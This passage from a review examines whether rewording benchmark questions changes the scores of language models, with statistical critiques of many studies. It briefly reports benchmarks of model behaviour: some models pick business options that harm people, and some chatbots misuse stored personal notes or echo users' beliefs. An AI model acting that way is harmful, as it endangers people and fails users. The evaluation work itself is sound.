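Gull and colleagues ran four models three more times on 300 problems in the original wording, and the scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 points. For Gemma 4 26B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rewording the problems changed the scores no more than repeating the runs did. The change was larger for Qwen3-235B-2507 and gpt-oss-20b, so the new wording probably affected them. Qwen3-235B-2507 had the largest change and was also the only one of the eleven models that answered without a separate reasoning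 stage, but one model is not enough to show that the two are connected.

The results are precise partly because the benchmark is easy. Six models score between 96.9% and 98.8% on the full benchmark, so a new wording can add few correct answers and would have to be very disruptive to remove many. Qwen3-235B-2507 and gpt-oss-20b have the lowest scores, 89.9% and 80.8%, and the least precise results. The check is therefore most reassuring about strong models on problems they find easy. Wording might matter more on harder problems, which would need a separate check.

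Whether 5 points is a sensible margin depends on how the score is used. It is small compared with the effect of some other settings, such as turning on reasoning, which raised the score of GPT-5.4 mini by 11.8 points and that of Gemma 4 26B by 7.0. But the six best models are less than 2 points apart, so their ranking could change even if each passed the equivalence test.

Some models did change places. Gull and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed. It was 0.72, so roughly 47 of the 55 pairs kept their order. For comparison, they repeatedly drew two separate sets of 275 problems in the original wording and ranked the models on each. The median τ was 0.81, and it was below 0.65 in 5% of the draws. So 0.72 is somewhat low but can occur without any rewording. A benchmark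 of this size can't reliably rank models that are so close together.

EngTrace also measures the share of the reference solution's intermediate values that appear in a response. Rewording changed this share by at most 2.3 points for any model, so it does not seem to have led models to very different derivations.

The results cover only the 114 templates that remained after filtering. Each problem also kept its numbers and structure, so a model that had memorised a method could still use it.

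### DPrivBench

DPrivBench asks whether an algorithm gives the level of privacy claimed in its description. Wang and colleagues ran their paraphrase check only on the 42 questions about advanced algorithms whose correct answer is "yes". Many of these questions restate published results in the original notation, so a model could say "yes" because the text looks familiar, without checking the argument.

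GPT-5 reworded each question, and a human expert checked that the meaning was unchanged and fixed formatting errors. The instructions were nearly the reverse of those for EngTrace. GPT-5 had to change every variable name and symbol, reorder the steps and present the algorithm in a different style, but keep the algorithm's name. In one question, the privacy parameter ε became ρ. In another, a high-level description of the exponential mechanism, a standard method for choosing privately among several options, became explicit steps for making the random choice. The second rewrite changes more than vocabulary, because the model being tested has to recognise that the steps do the same thing as the original description.

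New notation can also introduce confusion. Researchers in this field conventionally use ρ for the parameter of a related but different privacy guarantee, so a model that gets the reworded question wrong might have been misled by the letter.

Wang and colleagues tested the two models that were then the best on the benchmark. They reported accuracy before and after paraphrasing, with the standard deviation.

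| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.5% ± 3.9 | 81.0% ± 2.4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 77.1% ± 2.7 | 77.1% ± 5.5 |

In the main experiment, each model answered every question five times. If the paraphrase check also used five answers per question, its 42 questions produced 210 answers per model, and the result for Gemini 3 Pro changed by one answer. GPT-5 gave the same number of correct answers as before.

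Wang and colleagues conclude that memorisation alone does not explain the models' performance. The result fits that conclusion, but the set has only 42 questions, so each is worth 2.4 points. The standard deviations in the table measure how much the score varied between runs, but not how much it depends on which questions were in the set. Wang and colleagues do not report how many questions flipped between right and wrong, so the uncertainty of the change can only be guessed. If a tenth of the questions flipped in a single run, the smallest detectable difference would be about 14 points. Running each question five times reduces the noise from random answers, but not the uncertainty from the small set. The unchanged scores are stronger evidence against a large effect of familiar notation, around 20 points, than against an effect of 5 points.

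Another limitation is that the correct answer to every question in the check is "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100% in both wordings and seem perfectly robust. The two models did not do this, since they rejected about a fifth of the correct claims. Still, rewording the questions with the answer "no" as well would have shown whether the new notation makes models more or less likely to answer "yes" in general.

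The paraphrase check in EngTrace kept the symbols and formulas and changed the words around them, while the one in DPrivBench changed the symbols and kept the technical name. Neither check tests a plain-language version, which would have to replace both the symbols and the technical names.

### Checks on benchmarks of behaviour

Researchers also run paraphrase checks on benchmarks that measure a model's behavior rather than its knowledge, because they worry that its choices depend on incidental phrases in the prompt.

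*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gives models managerial decisions in which the option that meets the business goal harms people or, in a control set, only objects. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot misuses stored notes about a user by bringing them into unrelated conversations or by agreeing with the user's recorded beliefs. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProtectionBench, which tests whether a model would first attend to a person or animal in little danger or to an object about to be damaged.

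| Benchmark | Reworded text | Size of the check | Review of the rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManagerBench | Only the manager's goal | About 2,400 scenarios | People read a sample |
| PersistBench | The user's question | 50 samples | None described |
| ProtectionBench | The whole prompt | 262 of 285 prompts | Two models judged all of them, and the researchers read 50 |

Simhi and colleagues tested four models on two measures and found that paraphrasing changed seven of the eight results by about 1 point or less. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which avoided harming people in 61.2% of cases with the reworded goals, about 5 points more often than with the original wording. They describe the effect of paraphrasing as minimal, but this 5-point change is unlikely to be due to chance unless the scenarios are much more alike than they seem. The measure uses about 1,400 scenarios, so the standard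 error of the difference would be only about 1.8 points even if the two runs had used unrelated scenarios. The change also came from rewording just one element of the prompt. The other three models avoided harm either almost never (7%) or nearly always (88% and 96%), so a change in wording had less room to affect their choices.

Pulipaka and colleagues used only 50 samples in their paraphrase check. After paraphrasing, the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro brought private notes into unrelated conversations rose from 68% to 76%, while the rate fell from 70% to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 36% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rise of 8 points is a net change of 4 samples, which cannot be significant under McNemar's test. Even the most lopsided possibility, 4 new failures and no new successes, has a p-value of 0.125. Pulipaka and colleagues see the small changes as evidence that the benchmark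 does not depend on surface wording, but the data are also compatible with a considerable effect on individual models. On the other measure, agreement with the user's beliefs, Gemini 3 Pro failed on every sample in both wordings, so the check could only have revealed an improvement.

Li and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite the prompts. It had to keep the objects, numbers, times and order of the two options, and it could not add hazards or moral rules. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash then separately judged whether each rewrite had the same meaning, kept the constraints, read as natural English and differed substantially from the original. If either model found a fault, the researchers removed the prompt instead of repairing the rewrite.

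Their main experiment shows that a model's answers can vary a lot between identical runs when the choice is close. Each model answered every prompt four times in the same wording. At the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol switched between the two options on about 8% of the prompts, but MiniMax M3 did so on 75%. If researchers ran each wording only once, MiniMax M3 would produce many flips unrelated to the paraphrase. The 285 prompts are variations on only 34 physical scenarios, for example with a different breed of dog, so the benchmark's effective size is somewhere between 34 and 285. Li and colleagues group the prompts by scenario when they calculate intervals for the main results.

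### What a plain-language check would need

The five checks above all keep the language about as difficult as it was. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) moves further from standard benchmark prose, though it varies the writer's style and does not specifically remove technical terms. A model rewrites benchmark questions in the style of different personas. It has to keep all the information, add none, and make the result understandable to an English-speaking audience, or refuse if it is not confident that it can.

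*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* handles doubtful rewrites in a way that would also suit a technical benchmark. People first read the 60 rewrites per benchmark that changed performance the most. Two language models then separately judge whether each rewrite still supports the correct answers. The rewrites on which they disagree are used to calculate error bars for every score, which show how much the result depends on uncertain cases. Reading the most extreme examples is an efficient way to find faulty rewrites, but researchers who delete only the faults they find there would make a benchmark look more stable than it is, because faulty rewrites that did not change the outcome would remain.

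Engineering problems show why plain rewording is harder than paraphrasing at the same level. One of the questions in EngTrace is about the average time that a customer spends in an M/M/1/K queue. The code means that arrivals are random and independent, service times follow a particular random pattern, there is one server, and the system has room for K customers. An invented question of this type might give 10 arrivals an hour, an average service time of 4 minutes and K = 5. A plain-language version could read as follows:

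*A repair desk has one clerk and room for five people, including the one being served. People turn up independently and at random, ten an hour on average, and anyone who finds the room full goes away. Repairs take four minutes on average. However long a repair has already taken, the chance that it ends within the next minute is the same. How long does a person who gets in stay on average?*

The answer to both versions is 9.0 minutes. The fourth sentence sounds odd, and a rewriter aiming for natural prose might well drop it. The question would then be underspecified, because the average stay depends on how much the repair times vary. If every repair took exactly four minutes, the average stay would be shorter. A fair plain-language version of a technical question therefore tends to be longer than the original and to contain unusual sentences, and either difference could affect the score.

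A plain-language check also needs enough problems. If a share *f* of the *n* problems flip, the smallest detectable difference is roughly 2.8 × √(*f*/*n*). The table gives this difference in percentage points, assuming that the problems are independent.

| Pairs | 5% of problems flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 17.7 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 275 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
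| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Replacing technical vocabulary is a bigger change than rewording at the same level, so it will probably flip more answers between right and wrong. If a fifth of the problems flip, researchers need about 630 pairs of original and rewritten problems to detect a 5-point change in accuracy. The filters for EngTrace kept 275 of 450 rewrites. At that rate, researchers would have to start with more than 1,000 problems, and more still if several came from the same template.

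## Re-running general benchmarks with reworded questions

Most of the checks described so far cover a few dozen to a few hundred problems. Other researchers have reworded established benchmarks with thousands of questions, mostly on general knowledge, reading comprehension and school mathematics. With samples that large, there is little doubt about whether a score changed, but it is harder to tell how large the change is and whether the model under test or the rewriter caused it. Nearly all the paraphrases are same-level, and no study in this group compares technical with plain wording.

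### A lower score for most models

Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. The largest, MMLU, covers 57 subjects, including history, law and computer science. The model had to preserve each question's meaning and avoid negations, and the researchers left the four answer options unchanged. They excluded GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, because they considered such technical material impractical to paraphrase.

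The researchers ran 34 models on all six wordings. They then built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by choosing one of the six wordings at random for each question. They counted a model as worse under rewording if its score on the original text was above the middle half of those 1,000 scores. On MMLU, 28 models did worse, 5 stayed within the range and 1 did better. Results on the other benchmarks were similar.

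These counts show the direction of the change but give little information about its size. The comparison uses roughly 14,000 MMLU questions, so the random choices of wording nearly cancel out and the 1,000 scores lie close together. Suppose a model's answer depends on the wording for a fifth of the questions, and is right half the time on those. The scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.19 points, and the middle half would lie within about 0.13 points of the median, so a model that lost a quarter of a point would count as worse.

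The published averages allow only a rough estimate of how much accuracy fell with rewording. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 54% on both the first and fifth paraphrases. On the original wording, the average score was 53% on three of the benchmarks, including MMLU, and 59%, 63% and 71% on the others. The simple mean of these six figures is 58.7%, which suggests a fall of nearly 5 points. Weighting each benchmark by its number of questions gives a mean of 54.7% and a fall of less than 1 point. Lunardi and colleagues do not say which kind of average the 54% is, and the original and paraphrased averages may also come from slightly different sets of questions.

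The five weakest models all averaged 24%, about what guessing would give, and had almost identical scores on every benchmark. Models that pick the same option number for every question would produce this pattern, and rewording could not affect them. These five models may be the five that stayed within the range on MMLU, in which case almost every model whose answers depended on the questions did worse. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with Kendall's τ between the original and reworded rankings above 0.9 on each benchmark.

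On average, models' answers varied across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions. Nobody checked the paraphrases by hand. Lunardi and colleagues argue that they are sound because the number of different answers rises steadily as paraphrases are added, in any order, but faulty paraphrases would also make it rise. Human reviewers of other sets found that 4% to 12% of rewrites had changed the task, even after automatic checks. An error rate like that could lower a score by several points without any weakness in the model.

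### Which kinds of rewording cost the most

Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, separated five kinds of rewording: changing only the prepositions, replacing verbs and adjectives with synonyms, switching between active and passive, making the style more formal, and rewriting in African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote these paraphrases, as well as unrestricted ones for comparison. The researchers tested nine small models on eight MMLU subjects. Six of the models scored between 23% and 28% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The table shows the accuracy of the other three.

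| Model | Original wording | Five controlled kinds | Unrestricted paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.7% | 55.5% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.6% | 45.1% | 44.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.3% | 33.0% | 33.0% |

The largest change in average score is 2.4 points, but Chataigner and colleagues stress that such averages hide bigger effects in single subjects. For Gemma 3 12B, switching between active and passive voice lowered the score on abstract algebra by nearly 12%, while synonyms raised the score on econometrics by 5.6%. These are relative changes, and MMLU has only about 100 questions on each subject. If the model had solved 40 of the algebra questions, a fall of 12% would mean about 5 fewer correct answers.

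The algebra result also depends on active-passive rewriting, the least reliable of the five rewordings. In a check on another dataset, people approved only 43% of the active-passive rewrites that the automatic filter had accepted, compared with 93% of the formal ones. Many of the rejected rewrites had changed other words as well, so they did not isolate the effect of voice. The procedure can make effects look smaller than they are, because it keeps the original sentence whenever no paraphrase passes the filter.

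Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, testing 23 models on two reworded versions of 15,858 MMLU questions. In one version, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. In the other, a grammar parser picked a structural change that suited the sentence, such as turning active into passive, and the same model made the change without replacing words. Synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and restructuring lowered it by 1.6 points.

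Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on abstract grammar. Their published example suggests another explanation, which is that the rewriter replaced specialist terms despite instructions to keep them. The original question asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changed this option to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", from the name of a different theory to the meaningless label "Anticipation-benefit". Lunardi and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the answer options unchanged.

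If this happened often, much of the 7.7-point drop comes from destroying names that a well-informed person would also need. The ranking of the models barely changed (τ was 0.98), and the eight models that had scored at least 80% each lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points. Damaged questions would lower the scores of all good models by similar amounts, but so would a weakness that they all share.

The synonym version comes closer than anything else in these studies to replacing technical vocabulary, but it is not in plain language. Its phrase "ladder of necessities" is neither the technical term nor an explanation of it. A plain-language version would explain the term, for example as *the theory that people see to their most basic needs first*.

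Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *Brittlebench*. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways: by changing words, by changing sentence structure, and without restrictions. For each model, the researchers report the largest fall among the three, averaged over the benchmarks. It was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, between 0 and 1.2 points for six open-weight models, and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typing errors and spacing changes lowered the same eight models' scores by 6.5 to 9.4 points. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they note that a single run cannot separate the effect of wording from random variation.

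Faghih and colleagues found that all 13 models they tested did worse on average when GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, was reworded. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 94.0% of the problems in their original wording and averaged 89.7% across all wordings. But its score was 93.6% when each problem was scored by its most frequent outcome. Most of the problems it got wrong in some wording, it got wrong in only a minority of wordings. Either sensitivity to particular phrases or an occasional faulty paraphrase would produce this pattern. People who compared about 1,250 pairs judged that the two versions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases. If the remaining 2% to 8% all led to wrong answers, they would lower GPT-4.1's score by 2 to 7.5 points, and the observed drop of 4.3 points is within that range.

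| Study | What the models answered | Change in average score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | Six multiple-choice benchmarks | Roughly −1 to −5 (estimate) |
| Chataigner and colleagues | Eight MMLU subjects, three models above chance | −2.4 to +0.7 |
| Kostić and colleagues, sentence structure | MMLU | −1.6 |
| Kostić and colleagues, synonyms | MMLU | −7.7 |
| Romanou and colleagues | Six multiple-choice benchmarks | 0 to −1.2, but −5.7 for GPT-5 |
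| Faghih and colleagues | GSM8K | −3.3 to −6.4 |

### Best and worst results across many wordings

Thakur and colleagues report much larger effects because they measure something different. Their method, BenchDrift, rewords each problem many times and gives three figures for each model. *Reported* accuracy is the share of problems the model solves in the original wording, *worst* accuracy is the share it solves in every wording, and *best* accuracy is the share it solves in at least one.

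The worst-case score is the reported score minus the share of problems that the model solved originally but failed in some rewording. The best-case score is the reported score plus the share that it failed originally but solved in some rewording. The gap between them is therefore the share of problems for which at least one rewording changed whether the model succeeded.

Thakur and colleagues took 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems. Mistral Large wrote the rewordings, GPT-OSS-120B checked that the correct answer had not changed, and Llama 3.3 70B graded the responses. After checking, there were an average of 20.2 rewordings per problem, ranging from 3 to 92. Eight open-weight models of modest size answered each wording once, with randomness switched off. The table shows some of the results. Its last two columns, calculated from the published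 figures, give the share of originally correct answers that became wrong in at least one rewording and the share of originally wrong answers that became correct in at least one.

| Model and benchmark | Worst | Reported | Best | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 60% | 81% |
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 59% | 88% |
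| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU | 23.4% | 81.2% | 97.0% | 71% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 77% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 94% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH-Hard | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% | 100% | 41% |

Thakur and colleagues also ranked 32 kinds of rewording by the share of correct answers that became wrong. The share ranged from 11.7% for changes in whitespace to 48.9% for "interrogative expansion", which splits a problem into a series of questions. In one example of interrogative expansion, the original problem gives measurements for four books and asks for their total thickness. The printed extract of the reworded version asks how much thinner the third book is than the second, how thick the third book is, and how thick all four are together, but contains no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information, which was counted as a failure.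 If the full text had no measurements either, the reply was correct and the validator missed a faulty rewrite.

Other rewordings turned word problems into something closer to notation or code. Rewriting problems in programming form made 41.2% of correct answers wrong and 21.6% of wrong answers correct. In a published example about buying apples and oranges, the programming form gives the formula for the total, but Qwen3-8B still got the answer wrong. Thakur and colleagues measured that model at 48.0% on GSM8K in the original wording, while Faghih and colleagues measured it at 93.2%. Their different samples and prompts are unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points, and the two teams' results for Llama 3.1 8B differ by only about 2 points. Something in the set-up, such as a limit on response length, may have spoiled many of Qwen3-8B's answers. Such failures could occur with one wording and not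 another, and BenchDrift would count them as effects of the wording.

BenchDrift offers no evidence about plain language. Its catalogue of rewordings includes "simplify" and "casual tone", but neither is on the list of those that Thakur and colleagues ran. The only changes of tone or framing on that list are a polite version, a narrative version and ten personas, such as an artist, a chef and a farmer. The list also includes "added ambiguity" for long problems, which is an odd choice because the paraphrases must keep the same answer.

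### Why more wordings lower the worst score

Worst accuracy depends heavily on the number of wordings. If a model had a 94.8% chance of solving each problem, independently on every try, it would succeed on all 13 tries about 50% of the time and on all 20 tries about 34% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B's worst accuracy of 38.0% is between these two figures. Thakur and colleagues give two numbers of rewordings per problem, an average of 20.2 in the description of the experiment and "roughly 13" in a later analysis.

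Real answers are not independent, because a model solves some problems in almost any wording and fails others in almost any wording. Consider a model that always solves 80% of the problems, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on the remaining 10%, whatever the wording. Its expected score is 85%. With one rewording, its worst accuracy is 82.5% and its best is 87.5%. With 13 rewordings, they are almost exactly 80% and 90%. The gap doubles from 5 to 10 percentage points, even though wording has no effect on this model.

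The later analysis shows the same growth in real data. With about 13 rewordings, 67.2% of problems flipped at least once. A single rewording chosen at random revealed only 30% of those cases, or about a fifth of all problems, while five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that checking only one or two rewordings misses most of the effect.

Best accuracy also depends on the number of wordings, especially on multiple-choice questions. A model that guessed at random among four options would be right at least once in 13 tries 98% of the time. Seven of the eight models had a best accuracy between 92% and 97% on MMLU, so these scores provide almost no information about what the models know.

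Each added rewording makes it more likely that a problem has at least one faulty version, and one is enough to make its worst case a failure. Suppose that 4.2% of rewordings ask for something else, the lower of the two rates that human reviewers found in other sets, and that these errors fall on problems at random. With 13 rewordings, 43% of problems would have at least one faulty version, and with 20, 58% would. A model that scored 94.8% and was unaffected by wording would then have a worst-case accuracy of about 54% or 40%. These figures are rough, because errors probably cluster in certain problems and some faulty versions still lead to the expected answer. But they are close enough to the observed 38.0% that wording sensitivity cannot be assumed to be the main cause of the low score.

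The results of Faghih and colleagues support this caution. They also calculated the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording and the share it answers correctly in at least one, but they used milder paraphrases and checked them more strictly. On GSM8K, the gap between the two shares was at most 28 points for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 79 in BenchDrift, and at most 22 points for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 71.

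Thakur and colleagues repeated their experiment with three other combinations of models to test whether the results depend on which models wrote, checked and graded the rewordings.

| Rewriter | Validator | Grader | Problems lost | Problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.3 70B | 45.9% | 28.8% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral Large | Mistral Large | 36.2% | 26.0% |
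| Qwen3 30B | Mistral Large | Mistral Large | 34.5% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 30B | 34.0% | 25.9% |

The order of the models from most to least fragile hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98. Changing only the rewriter moved the losses by 1.7 points, but across all combinations of rewriter, validator and grader they varied by 11.9 points, about a quarter of the original figure. Thakur and colleagues describe this variation as within the confidence intervals of their main results, but it is well outside them, since those intervals are between ±1.8 and ±4.4 points. The choice of validator and grader therefore affects how large the losses are.

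The larger problem, which they acknowledge, is that no person checked either the validator or the grader. Several language models could agree because they make the same mistakes. A grader that is more lenient towards answers to the original wording would also make losses look larger and gains look smaller. The other limits they name are that the questions in all three benchmarks have a single correct answer, that some of the tested models come from the same families as the rewriters and graders, and that the method is expensive.

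### Strong models have more to lose

Thakur and colleagues found that weak models gain more problems from rewording than they lose, while strong models lose far more than they gain. They infer that the best models on a benchmark are "the ones whose scores depend most on the wording". The net loss rises almost linearly with the reported score, with a correlation of 0.98.

Much of this pattern follows from the starting scores. A model that scores 94.8% can lose up to 94.8 points but gain at most 5.2, while one that scores 9.0% can gain up to 91 points but lose at most 9.0. If rewording flipped the same share of right answers as wrong ones, the net loss would still rise with the starting score, and models that started below 50% would gain points.

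The table above gives each model's losses as a share of the questions it originally answered correctly. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-20B got 60% of these questions wrong in at least one rewording, and Mistral 7B got 94% wrong. On MATH-Hard, Mistral 7B got all of them wrong in at least one rewording. By this measure, the stronger models are more stable, which is the opposite of the published conclusion. Counting points lost is also misleading in the synonym experiment. Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more points on MMLU, but the smallest models scored so close to chance that they had little to lose. On their other two benchmarks, which cover reading comprehension and clinical questions, larger models tended to lose less.

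Thakur and colleagues argue that the flips are more than noise because the eight models largely agree on which kinds of rewording do the most damage, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. This is good evidence against pure chance, but it does not show that the models are at fault. All eight received the same rewordings, and a kind that often produces faulty text would hurt all of them.

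In BenchDrift, rewording broke 38.1% of the correct answers that the model had given with low confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its own words, and 18.5% of those it had given with high confidence. Rewordings broke 19.6% of correct answers when the length stayed about the same, 28.9% when the text got shorter and 34.7% when it more than doubled. Plain-language versions tend to be longer than the original, so they may break more answers too, although the longer texts in BenchDrift also differ in other ways.

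### Measuring the noise floor

Changing the whitespace in a word problem does not normally change what it asks, but in BenchDrift it turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones. Some of this may be a real weakness, since Romanou and colleagues also found that spacing affects scores. But part of it is probably random variation between tries. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem, and *p* does not depend on the wording, two separate tries give different outcomes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a problem that the model solves 70% of the time, that is 42%.

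Turning off sampling randomness does not remove this uncertainty. The model then gives the same answer to the same text, but when two continuations are almost equally likely, any small edit can change which one it picks. Comparing a rewording with a whitespace edit is therefore more informative than comparing it with zero. The breakage rate was 37 percentage points higher for interrogative expansion than for whitespace edits, and about 16 points higher for a narrative style (27.9%). The more direct control, covered in a later section, gives the model as many tries at the original wording as there are rewordings.

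Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, show how to measure a noise floor properly. They placed about 10,000 tokens (word pieces) of meaningless invented words in front of unchanged benchmark questions. With the usual randomness on, each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts. For each question, they subtracted the share of correct answers without the text from the share with it. The average of these differences is the change in the score, and the average of their sizes, ignoring sign, is what they call instability. If one question goes from 80% to 50% correct and another from 50% to 80%, the score does not change, but the instability is 30 points.

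Instability is never zero, because two sets of 20 answers differ by chance. To estimate this difference, the researchers drew both sets from the answers to the unchanged question and calculated the instability as if one set had come from the question with the added text. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average, called the noise floor, from the observed value. All figures in the table are in percentage points, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

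| Model and benchmark | Change in score | Observed instability | Noise floor | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPQA | −0.2 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | −2.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

Noise accounted for about four fifths of the apparent instability of gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, even with 20 answers per condition, but less than a fifth for Mistral Large 3 on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GPQA looks less stable than GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro before correcting for noise, and more stable afterward. Most of the paraphrase studies above collected one answer per wording, so their results are far noisier, and they give no estimate of how much of the instability is noise.

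The researchers also calculated the average fall among the tenth of questions that the added text hurt most. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, it was 36.8 points, with a noise floor of 10.6, so selecting the worst cases from noisy data produces a fall of more than 10 points even when nothing has changed. BenchDrift's worst accuracy is also based on the worst cases, but Thakur and colleagues do not subtract a noise floor.

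A real effect remained after the correction, and it was almost entirely specific to each model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, so a question that became harder for one model was no more likely to become harder for another. Random error alone cannot explain this lack of agreement, because each model's changes were fairly consistent between two halves of its answers. Rewording could have a different effect from added text, since a confusing paraphrase may cause several models to fail. Researchers could check whether the same paraphrases change different models' results, and then have people read the paraphrases on which most models fail, because those are the most likely to be faulty.

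Letting models reason before answering reduced the instability. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang asked GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points after correction for noise. GPT-5.4 became much more stable when they raised its reasoning effort from none to low, and its accuracy without the added text rose from 81.2% to 87.9%. Raising the effort further did not bring steady gains. Even at high effort, the added text made some questions much harder. Calculation errors had largely disappeared at that setting, but the model still sometimes solved a different problem from the one asked.

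## Coding experiments that separate wording from information

People who describe a technical problem in everyday words usually both change the tone and leave out facts. An invented bug report might read *parse_date() raises a ValueError for two-digit years. Expected behaviour: 00–68 map to 2000–2068, and 69–99 map to 1969–1999.* A hurried colleague would more likely type *parse_date crashes on two-digit years, fix it*. The short request is more casual, but it also omits the rule for choosing the century. A model that puts the boundary at 50 would fix the crash, but its code would read 55 as 1955 and fail a test that expects 2055.

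Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks when the wording is formal and complete, and 50% when it is casual and short. Those two scores don't show whether the tone or the missing facts caused the 10-point drop. A third version could separate the two by changing the tone and keeping every fact: *fix parse_date, it blows up on two-digit years. 00-68 should be 2000-2068, 69-99 should be 1969-1999*. A score of 59% on this version would mean that the missing facts caused nearly all of the drop, and a score of 51% would mean that the tone did. A fourth version, formal but incomplete, would show whether a casual tone lowers the score more when facts are also missing.

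Task descriptions also differ in technical vocabulary, which in programming is hard to separate from the facts. Someone who has never seen the code would write "the program stops when I type a date like 3/4/25". This leaves out the jargon, but also the name of the faulty function, which a coding agent could have searched for.

### Benchmarks with two wordings per task

Two early benchmarks describe every task in two ways. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced CanItEdit, a set of 105 code-editing problems written by eight experienced programmers. Each problem has a "descriptive" instruction, which spells out the change, and a "lazy" one, which resembles what people typically ask. The same hidden tests apply to both. All 19 models did better with the descriptive instructions, by 8.7 points on average. GPT-4 solved 63.3% of the problems with descriptive instructions and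 52.0% with lazy ones. But the descriptive instructions averaged 82 tokens and the lazy ones 36, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tone from the effect of detail.

BigCodeBench (2024) has the same ambiguity. Its 1,140 tasks come in a Complete version, with parameter types, usage examples and notes, and an Instruct version, which condenses them into a short request. BigCodeBench reports that models scored 8.5% lower on average with the short requests. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) attributes the drop to the missing details and examples. Later researchers have used the short version to represent real users' requests. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), for instance, uses it for 148 hard tasks because it is closer to natural queries.

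When a language model writes both versions of a task description, its instructions can cause wording and information to change together. *RefactorBench* (2025) prompted GPT-4 Turbo to make each lazy instruction "less specific" and to write it in "human-like prose", which changed content and tone at the same time. For the descriptive instruction, GPT-4 Turbo also received the file of tests that would check the solution, so the longer version could contain hints that no user would have.

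In *NaturalEdit*, Tang, Meininger and colleagues (2026) later used CanItEdit to test whether a model handles vague requests better if it first works in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 summarise the existing code in words, edit the summary to reflect the requested change, and only then edit the code. Compared with editing the code directly, this raised the score by 0.5 points on lazy instructions and lowered it by 4.5 points on descriptive ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that the extra step makes the model more robust to vague instructions, but half a point on 105 problems is about half a problem. The loss is more informative, because most errors arose when the summary dropped or simplified something the edit depended on, such as a boundary condition. Careless paraphrasing of a task description can lose information in the same way.

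Even the lazy instructions may be more careful than those programmers write in practice. *EDIT-Bench* (2025) finds that instructions programmers typed while working are much more informal and less well specified than those in CanItEdit and similar collections.

### How RealSWE takes a request apart

*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2026) came closer to real use by rewriting existing benchmark tasks as user-style requests, based on patterns in real developers' conversations with coding agents. Kim and colleagues point out that this rewriting changes several properties of a description at once, so a lower score can't be traced to any one of them. They designed RealSWE to vary the properties separately.

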